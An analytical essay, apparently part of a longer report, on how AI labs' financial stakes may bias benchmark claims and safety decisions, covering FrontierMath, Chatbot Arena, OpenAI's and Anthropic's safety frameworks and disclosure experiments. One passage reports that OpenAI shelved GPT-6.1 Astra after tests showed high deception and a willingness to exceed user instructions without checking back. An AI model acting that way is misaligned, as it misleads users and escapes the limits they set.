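Epoch AI, a research organization that tests models, compared published scores for eight models, each from a different developer, with its own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. It found no significant difference for any model. Seven of the published scores came from the labs and one from another evaluator. Six of the labs' seven scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so comparing the scores of any single model would not reliably reveal an exaggeration of a few points. The average difference is only about one standard error from zero,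 so the labs may have overstated their scores slightly or not at all.

A larger comparison from 2026 found an even smaller gap, averaging about 0.2 points in the labs' favor, according to *How We Built This*, the project's methodology page. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both sides. The project also set aside unusually large gaps in case they were data-entry errors, but those gaps would include any serious exaggeration. Neither comparison can detect whether a model trained on the test questions, because that would inflate its score no matter who ran the test.

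An average difference near zero can also result from large differences in both directions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. Where more than one organization had reported on the same measure, scores diverged by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. The near-zero averages therefore cover only the small minority of scores that another party had checked.

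Outside checks are rare even for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. *The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on such models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two reports copied at least some competitors' scores from other reports, so a model's apparent lead might come from differences in how the teams ran the test.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

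Two honest teams can get different scores from the same model if one phrases the question differently, gives the model more computing time, lets it use tools such as a calculator, or tests a slightly different version.

*dQwen3.5* (2026) retested competing models under its own setup and found a median difference of about two points from the published scores. Two coding scores differed by roughly 13 points, with one falling from 57.9% to 44.5%, because the original teams had generated or cleaned up the models' answers differently. The researchers who ran the retests applied the same settings to every model, but they too had an interest in the comparison because they had their own model to promote.

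Epoch AI has found gaps of similar size. In 2024 Anthropic reported that a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55% and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. More recent models seem less sensitive to these settings. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and settings on one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much variation as chance alone would produce on so few questions.

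Test settings can also change how well a lab's rivals appear to perform. Fortune (2026) tracked the scores OpenAI published for its Astra model in September 2026. The score for a competing Anthropic model on one test dropped from 87.8% to 78% within about three hours, then rose to 83% by the next day. OpenAI said that it always verifies scores before publication and that changes between draft and final versions are normal. The ARC Prize Foundation, an outside organization, confirmed one of Astra's own most striking scores, 99.9% with a particularly powerful setup.

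These explanations show that a gap is poor evidence of dishonesty, but they don't explain why a team publishes the number it does. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that computers can search it. The researchers ran each model with many plausible prompts and found that most published scores were above the median for those prompts. Developers may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development, without intending to mislead. Choosing the best result still makes the score too high, as it does when a team reports the best of ten measures.

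*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that labs now present their models mainly through press releases and blog posts that highlight selected benchmarks. Even if an outside check confirmed every score in such a post, the selection could still give too favorable a picture of the model.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians, unpublished to keep labs from training on them. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems, according to Fortune (2025). On December 20 OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said o3 could get over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana), meaning that the model used a great deal of computing power on each problem.

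On the same day, a new version of Epoch AI's paper thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The four earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI. In January a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the company's role.

Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalizing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others.

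The contract also barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 launch. It had been free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and said the organization should have negotiated harder. OpenAI thus controlled when the public learned of its interest in the test, which was the day it announced a record score.

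Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Critics answered that a lab can benefit from a test without training on it, by testing successive versions of a model on it and keeping the changes that raise the score. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems the model had never seen.

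The set of 50 was a sensible but fairly weak safeguard. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions the lab has, its score on the other 50 would have to fall to about 12% before the difference became statistically significant. A lab could therefore gain several points from its access undetected.

Epoch AI published its own result for o3, a score of around 10%, on April 18, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's December results had included a similar score alongside a higher one. The released model had smaller computing budgets than the one OpenAI tested in December, according to Dataconomy, and Epoch AI used an updated version of FrontierMath. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimized the released model for cost and usefulness, Candid.Technology reports. The ARC Prize Foundation also found the released o3 weaker than the December version on its own reasoning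 test, according to The Decoder.

These differences probably explain the gap, and nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. The 25% score was accurate, but it came from a system that OpenAI wasn't selling. Someone who read about that score and then paid for o3 got a model that scored about 10%.

The acknowledgment in Epoch AI's paper, like OpenAI's note about Altman and Retro, was accurate but left out the terms. Our World in Data set a better example in 2026 by disclosing, in a data note on its FrontierMath scores, that OpenAI has exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

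### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer. A statistical method turns the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings, so a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some labs had tested many unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google was testing ten in early 2025. The study found no unreleased versions from academic labs.

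To test how much a lab could gain from a second try, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a lab that can pick its best score benefits from this noise. A margin of about 20 points either way implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score two standard deviations too high, or about 20 points, by luck alone.

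The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks toward zero as new votes come in. Arena's estimate of the gain from luck seems more realistic. But 11 points can change a model's rank when several models have similar scores, and a lab gets most of its publicity at launch, before many new votes have arrived.

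A lab that tests several versions of a model can gain from real differences between them as well as from luck. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. If one version really is better, the lab should release it, and Arena argues that helping labs find their best model is good. Readers still need to know how many versions the lab tried. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first response skipped this point. Arena later promised that if a lab had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score.

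The critics also had an interest. Several worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this in the paper.

Outsiders can sometimes allow for private testing without knowing whether it took place. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) sets out a method for calculating whether a published lead is bigger than selection among an assumed number of hidden model versions could produce. If it isn't, the researchers say only that the lead is compatible with selection, not that the lab hid anything.

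### Claims about work in the real world

Benchmark scores are the easiest capability claims to check. A claim that a model sped up a company's research is harder to check because it depends on that company's staff, data and choice of task. Outside tests of such claims have sometimes produced much worse results than the developer's own tests.

In a well-known example from medicine, the US company Epic, which makes software for patient records, supplied hospitals with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the model scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy. The measure is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized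 Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it, and found a score of 0.63. At the alert level the study used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

This gap may also have innocent causes. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that medical models often do worse on patients unlike those in their training data, and that doctors keep records to treat people, not to train software. Developers can hardly discover such problems from their own data, which is a reason to have someone else run the test even if no one doubts the developer's honesty.

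*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reviews a GitHub study in which programmers using the company's Copilot assistant finished a task about 55% faster. In a later trial by METR, an independent research organization, 16 experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools. Both results predate today's far more capable tools. They are compatible, because METR's volunteers worked on large, mature projects, while GitHub set a small, well-defined task. But GitHub chose a task on which its own product did well. METR's volunteers had also expected to be 24% faster, and still thought afterward that the tools had helped. A venture's scientists could likewise sincerely overestimate how much time a model saved them.

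### The missing comparison

All of this evidence concerns companies' interest in their own products. No published study seems to have compared labs' claims about deployments at companies their leaders own with their claims about deployments at unconnected companies. A lab wants its model to look good in both cases, so a difference would suggest that the leaders' ownership influenced the claims.

Researchers would start with a full list of the labs' announcements with outside companies and record whether a lab leader held a stake in the company on the day of each announcement. They would then match each company in which a leader held a stake with unconnected partners of the same lab, in the same field and of similar size and age. Without matching, they might mistake the habits of young biotech companies for an effect of the stake.

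Next, someone would remove the names of companies, people and models from the announcements, as Heres and colleagues did with drug names. Two reviewers would grade each claim on fixed questions, such as whether the baseline was strong, whether the announcement gave the number of attempts, and whether the headline matched the data. They would also guess which claims involved a stake. If they guessed well, the blinding would have failed, which is a real danger in a field where everyone would recognize the stem cell project. Where an outsider had later measured the same thing, the researchers could compare that figure with the announced one.

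The main obstacle is the small number of ventures. If labs overstated 20% of ordinary claims and 40% of claims about ventures, the researchers would need about 80 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The court's list of Altman's investments has nine companies, and few of them have announced a measurable result with OpenAI. With ten venture claims and 100 others, the study could reliably detect a difference only if labs overstated more than 60% of the venture claims. Pooling claims from several labs would help, as would grading claims on a scale instead of sorting them into two categories.

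Researchers could also follow the same partner before and after a lab's leader buys or sells a stake in it. Like Oostrom's comparison of trials of the same drugs, this would remove most of the differences between companies. Altman's sale of his Reddit shares is one possible case, but there may be too few others for a study.

Hidden stakes would make a real effect harder to detect. If a quarter of the supposedly unconnected partners had a lab leader among their investors, the 20% rate in that group would rise to 25%, and the researchers would need about 150 claims in each group instead of 80. They could reduce this error by searching company filings and funding announcements, but only the leaders could supply a complete list of their investments.

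## What the record shows about safety decisions

Outsiders can sometimes check a benchmark score by rerunning the test, but safety judgments are harder to check because a bad one usually has no visible result. If a lab skips a precaution that would have prevented an accident in one release out of a hundred, the other 99 will make the precaution look unnecessary. To tell whether a leader's stake affected such a decision, outsiders mostly have to look at who classified the risk, who could overrule them, and what those people owned.

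None of the episodes below links a leader's stake in a venture to a safety decision. But the labs' rules give a few people a great deal of discretion, so a stake could influence such a decision.

### How a stake could affect a safety decision

A leader could help a venture by treating its use of a model as limited research. If a dozen scientists at one company use the model, and both companies call the work a collaboration, the lab may decide that its release rules don't apply and so publish no safety report. That decision is often reasonable, since a model with a dozen users can usually do less harm than one with hundreds of millions. But the number of users is a poor guide to biological risk, because one careless or malicious person might be enough to do the harm. Treating the use as limited research also saves the venture time and keeps details of its research from competitors.

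The lab could also give the venture dangerous capabilities early, or with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main set of rules for severe risks, allows the company to reserve such capabilities for trusted users and lists "trusted customer relationships" among the ways to establish trust. A company that the chief executive funded would easily meet this criterion, while a rival with equally careful scientists might not.

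Access to an AI model is worth more when fewer people have it. OpenAI first offered its GPT-6 Astra model to a limited set of organizations and kept its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This was a sensible precaution, but a leader with a stake in one of the chosen companies would profit from keeping everyone else out. A stake could therefore make a lab too strict as well as too lax. The limits on AlphaFold 3 raised the same problem, because they could serve both biosecurity and Isomorphic's commercial interests.

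A venture may also need a model by a certain date, perhaps to have results in time for a funding round. Suppose a three-month safety review would cost the venture $30 million in delays and lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The review would be worth $100 million to the public, more than three times its cost to the venture. But a leader who owns 20% of the venture would lose $6 million from the delay and get almost none of the benefit.

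A three-month delay to a flagship model would cost the lab far more than $6 million, so the leader's stake in a venture adds little to the existing pressure to avoid delay. A stake probably matters most for a custom model that brings the lab little revenue and that few outsiders know about.

### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that crosses the High threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that crosses the Critical threshold needs them even during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

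Before OpenAI deploys a model, staff run automated tests and compile a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without consulting them. The board can reverse his decision.

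On paper, this arrangement gives Altman the last word inside the company on the safety of a model meant for Retro. A chief executive is an obvious choice to make the final decision, but the framework has no provision on decision-makers' outside interests. A general company policy on conflicts might still apply, and Altman could designate a colleague to decide for him, though the colleague would probably still report to him. Members of the advisory group who want another term also have some reason to avoid annoying him.

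Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material. They can also report suspected violations. These are useful checks on a decision a leader might prefer to keep quiet, but only if employees know about the decision.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier models and the European Union's code of practice. Under these rules, OpenAI writes a report on each covered model and documents why it considers the risk acceptable. The rules cover internal deployments only "in some cases". They refer readers to the earlier framework for details of who approves a deployment, and they have no provision on outside interests either.

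Outsiders can't easily tell who does the daily assessment work. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. The company had hired a new head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic that February.

### Whether the rules covered GPT-4b micro

GPT-4b micro, the protein model that OpenAI built for its work with Retro, is a hard case for deciding what counts as a deployment under OpenAI's framework. The framework applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't address. It gives as an example "every frontier model" that the company plans to deploy externally, but a custom model for one partner doesn't clearly fit that description. The version quoted here dates from April 2025, three months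 after the press first reported on the model, so an earlier version applied when the project began.

A footnote in OpenAI's framework probably exempts GPT-4b micro from additional safety measures. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model from one that fell below the High threshold, the new model ordinarily needs none. GPT-4b micro came from a scaled-down GPT-4o, and OpenAI wrote in the same framework that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology.

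The footnote makes an exception if there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. OpenAI trained GPT-4b micro on protein data to make it better at one kind of biology, so someone had to judge whether the exception applied. Under the current framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases.

The usual tests might not have helped much. They measure whether a model can give useful information about the stages of making a biological weapon and do things such as order materials online. A model that mostly writes amino-acid sequences could fail all of these and still be very good at designing proteins. Redesigning stem cell factors isn't dangerous in itself, but a reviewer would want to know whether the same model could improve a toxin.

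Even if OpenAI carried out a full assessment, it probably didn't have to publish it under its own framework, which requires public results only for "major deployments". Later rules might not require publication for a similar model today either. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably far more than a scaled-down model needs. The law also doesn't treat giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. These limits are reasonable for a law aimed at the largest models, but a lab could comply with it and publish nothing about a custom model for its leader's venture.

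### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on periodic risk reports and includes procedures for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review that takes place before internal deployment, so internal use gets more attention than in OpenAI's rules for regulators. The report also contains Claude's review of the risk assessment. This might catch mistakes, but it isn't an independent evaluation, since Anthropic built Claude.

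The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shared the final decision between the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. This makes it harder for one leader's interest to determine the outcome, but less so if the chief executive can replace the officer. Anthropic also has a policy on reporting violations and protecting staff who report them.

Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. xAI's risk framework, published in August 2025, makes a staff member responsible for each main area of risk. In both companies, the reviewers work for a leader, Hassabis or Musk, who also has interests in other companies. An xAI reviewer who delayed a model would also delay Musk's other products.

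### The bodies meant to be independent

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI declined to say why Altman left, but his departure removed a conflict of interest, because he had been helping to oversee his own decisions.

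The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the committee in October 2025, when they conditionally approved OpenAI's restructuring. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but may only observe meetings of the company's board. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the returns to shareholders. That should also rule out considering a director's interest in a venture, but nobody can enforce the rule against interests they don't know about.

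The boards of the OpenAI foundation and the company shared all but one member in January 2026, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a critic of the arrangement, told the Chronicle that it "does not speak to independent decision-making". Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argues that the foundation's 26% stake in the company lets commercial success pay for charity.

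That stake affects the two kinds of conflict differently. If OpenAI moved $100 million in value to a venture, the foundation would lose $26 million, so it has a good reason to object to such favors. But it also profits when OpenAI releases a successful model sooner, so it has no financial reason to insist on a longer safety review. The committee also can't intervene in a decision it doesn't know about. It will certainly hear about a flagship model, but it may not hear about a custom model that the advisory group has classed as research.

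Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally choose most of the company's directors, goes further in removing financial interests because its trustees hold no shares in Anthropic. In the formula for two stakes, this sets *x* to zero but doesn't affect *y*, any stake a trustee may have in another company that uses Claude.

The trust influences releases mainly through the directors it chooses. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, those directors may legally weigh the public interest against the share price. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with commentary from the trustees, who could use it to object to a decision. But they would first have to learn about the decision, probably from the company they oversee.

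### Murati's testimony

The most serious allegation about a leader and a safety review comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. In a video deposition that the Oakland court saw on May 6, 2026, she testified that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided an upcoming model didn't need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

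Murati reportedly checked with the company's lawyer, Jason Kwon, and had the model reviewed. If so, the safeguard worked, but only because she doubted what Altman, her chief executive, had told her. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when lawyers asked Murati whether Altman had been candid with her by the fall of 2023, she answered "not always".

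Musk's lawyers cited Murati's testimony when they attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination the following week, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury never ruled on whose account was right. Murati spoke under oath, which adds considerable weight to her account, but she was recalling a conversation from years earlier and now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a competitor of OpenAI. Altman might also have sincerely misunderstood the legal advice.

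The trial also covered an episode in which Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor, tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led the board to briefly fire Altman in 2023. The episode shows that a favored partner can get a model before the safety review is finished, but it isn't evidence about Altman's personal investments, because Microsoft was not his venture.

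Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who also testified, conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. OpenAI has also changed its rules since 2023, so that the advisory group, not the legal department, now decides whether an unclear case needs review. A leader could no longer avoid review by citing a supposed opinion from the lawyers, but could still act without the group.

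### Models that the labs held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence on the other side. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back.

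OpenAI dropped a flagship model a few weeks before its planned launch because of its own tests, even though doing so was expensive. The decision is good evidence that the tests can change what the company does. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI puts safety first when it conflicts with profit, because customers don't want a deceptive assistant that exceeds its instructions either. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

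OpenAI had already slowed model development that summer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

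The framework left OpenAI's leaders a lot of discretion. It requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI continued some training of Astra under stricter security while it paused other work. That may well have complied with the rule, but the people who judged whether the safeguards were good enough worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

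In a broader step, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had sold shares to the public only weeks earlier, so the pause presumably had a cost for its new investors. If a lab lets selected partners use a model during such a pause, being selected becomes more valuable.

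None of these decisions concerned a venture. They show that labs will sometimes give up a large commercial gain under public scrutiny. But a leader deciding whether a small biotech company needs a full safety review faces much less scrutiny, and might gain more personally from a lenient decision.

### Records that would show a link

To show that a stake influenced a safety decision, investigators would need to compare how a lab treated its leader's ventures with how it treated similar partners. They would also need a record of what each decision-maker owned and when.

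| Decision | Records to compare | Possible sign of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Classing a custom model as research | The advisory group's written reasons for ventures' models and for other partners' models | Ventures' models escape a full review more often |
| Granting access to restricted capabilities | Applications, approvals, refusals and the limits on each user | Ventures get access sooner or with fewer checks than equally qualified applicants |
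| Setting a release date | Test schedules, messages with the venture and the dates of its funding rounds | The lab shortens a test after the venture asks for an earlier date |

OpenAI probably has many of these records already, because its framework requires it to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, also proposes requiring structured safety documentation before the company continues a certain kind of major training run. The Safety and Security Committee could ask for the records now. A court could also order OpenAI to produce them, as one did with the list of Altman's investments.

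A single case would rarely be enough to show that a conflict of interest affected a safety decision. Suppose a lab normally gives 80% of its custom models a full safety review. If one venture's model doesn't get one, that could easily be chance, since one in five models goes without. If the models of three ventures all go without, the probability of that happening by chance is 0.2³, or less than 1%, and the lab would need to explain why.

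## Experiments on disclosure

Most of the records that would show whether a stake influenced a decision are confidential, so outsiders usually have to rely on disclosure. Disclosure is easy to adopt because the leader can keep the stake and the lab can keep its plans. In theory, readers who know about an interest will discount the interested party's claims by about the right amount. Researchers have tested this theory in randomized experiments for more than 20 years, with mixed results, and in some experiments disclosure left people worse off.

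### Coins in a jar

In the best-known experiment, from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of coins in jars. The guessers saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent each guesser a suggested value.

The researchers paid some advisers for accurate guesses and others for high ones. In one of the groups whose advisers were paid for high guesses, a note in large type under the adviser's suggestion warned the guesser about this incentive. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for 147 students and six jars worth $18.16 on average.

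| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

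Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but guessers discounted them by only about $2.50 more. Guessers' errors grew and their pay fell, although the drop in pay was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The experiment was flawed because nearly everyone underestimated the jars, which sometimes made inflated advice more accurate than honest advice. A second experiment, with 261 people, used local houses instead and gave the guessers enough information to make sensible estimates. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. This time guessers discounted the advice significantly more after a disclosure, and the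 discounting tended to make them more accurate, but not by enough to make up for the worse advice. A later replication found the same exaggeration by advisers, but little or no effect on the guessers' accuracy. Across the two house experiments combined, guessers still earned less with disclosure.

Even a blunt warning may not help much once people have seen a number. Cain and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers to questions such as the population of the United States. The suggestions were 50% too high or too low. Some students also read that the suggestions came from someone who wanted their answers to be too high. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. A figure such as "50-fold" in a lab's announcement may well influence readers in the same way, even if a note at the bottom discloses the conflict of interest.

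### Pressure to follow advice

Disclosure can also make people follow advice they distrust. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports experiments in which members of the public chose between two lotteries with small prizes, such as gift cards and chocolate bars. One lottery was plainly better, and 98% of people in a pretest preferred it. Advisers received a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery. Choosers could see all the prizes, so they didn't need the advice.

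| Experiment | No disclosure | Adviser disclosed | Third party disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 42% | 76% | Not tested |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | Not tested |
| Adviser or third party | Not tested | 75% | 53% |
| Whether the adviser knew of the disclosure | Not tested | 77% | 60% if the adviser knew, 43% if not |
| Choice made in private | 12% | 42% | Not tested |

When advisers disclosed that they would be paid if the chooser took the worse lottery, choosers trusted the advice less, but they felt more pressure to help the adviser and found it more awkward to refuse. They apparently heard "I get paid if you choose B" as a request. In another group, 71% of choosers took the worse lottery in front of the adviser, but only 41% stuck with it when they could reconsider alone.

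The advisers' own choices fit the idea that disclosure eases guilt. Advisers whose choosers had taken the worse lottery could then play either lottery themselves. In the first experiment, 62% of those who had disclosed their interest picked the better lottery, compared with 33% of those who hadn't. The gap was smaller and not significant in the second experiment, so this evidence is only suggestive.

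An employee might feel pressure to do a lab's chief executive a favor, while someone reading the lab's announcement at home is unlikely to feel much. If a chief executive tells a safety reviewer in person that he owns part of the company waiting for the model, the reviewer learns both about the conflict and what the boss would like. Sah and colleagues' results suggest that someone else should disclose the conflict, and that the reviewer should be able to decide without the chief executive present.

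### When disclosure makes advisers more careful

*Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure can increase or reduce bias in advice, depending on what advisers think people in their position are supposed to do. Disclosure tended to increase bias when ordinary participants played financial advisers, a role in which they considered self-interest normal, but tended to reduce it when they played medical advisers. Among real financial and medical professionals, it typically reduced bias, perhaps because it reminded them to put clients first.

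It isn't obvious which group a lab leader resembles. Altman has claimed something like a professional duty to put safety first. But a company announcement is also marketing, which most people expect to present the product favorably.

Reputation may also restrain advisers, but disclosure can apparently weaken its effect. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, in which advisers had to care about their reputation with clients. Their concern limited bias only when the conflict was undisclosed. Perhaps advisers with a disclosed conflict felt they had less of a reputation to protect.

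### Doctors and journal reviewers

In *A randomized study of how physicians interpret research funding disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 269 internists summaries of invented trials of three made-up drugs. The trials had high, medium or low rigor. Some summaries named a drug company as the funder, some named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and some named nobody.

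In one experiment, doctors were half as willing to prescribe a drug after an industry-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one, even when the methods were the same, according to BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012). They could tell good trials from bad ones, but they rated industry-funded trials lower at every level of rigor. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, objected that doctors should judge a trial by its design, not by who paid for it.

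Drazen has a point, since ignoring a sound trial can harm patients. But a careful design doesn't show how many disappointing trials the company left unpublished, so it is reasonable to trust even a rigorous company-funded trial somewhat less. The doctors had no way to know how much less. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) points out that they also knew the trials were invented and that the researchers wanted to see how they would react to funding. That probably made them more suspicious than they would be in everyday practice.

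Later trials found less effect from disclosure. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomized trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that these disclosures greatly affected the doctors' confidence in a study's conclusions. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* gave Dutch psychiatrists a summary about an invented antipsychotic. Disclosing industry funding didn't change their ratings, although many of them were wary of the industry. They were more critical when the summary reported a positive result, regardless of who had funded the study.

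The most realistic test took place at a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned 838 reviewers of 1,480 manuscripts to receive either the authors' full conflict statements or none. For manuscripts with a declared conflict, reviewers who saw the statements gave an average score of 2.96 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.85. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.26, so the statements are unlikely to have lowered scores by more than 0.05 points.

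The reviewers considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. But when the researchers asked them what score they would have given in the other group, their answers nearly matched their actual scores. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don't Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that reviewers had no clear guidelines on how a conflict should affect their evaluation. The reviewers may also have had no reason to give lower scores, since the sponsored studies in the Cochrane review looked about as good as the others.

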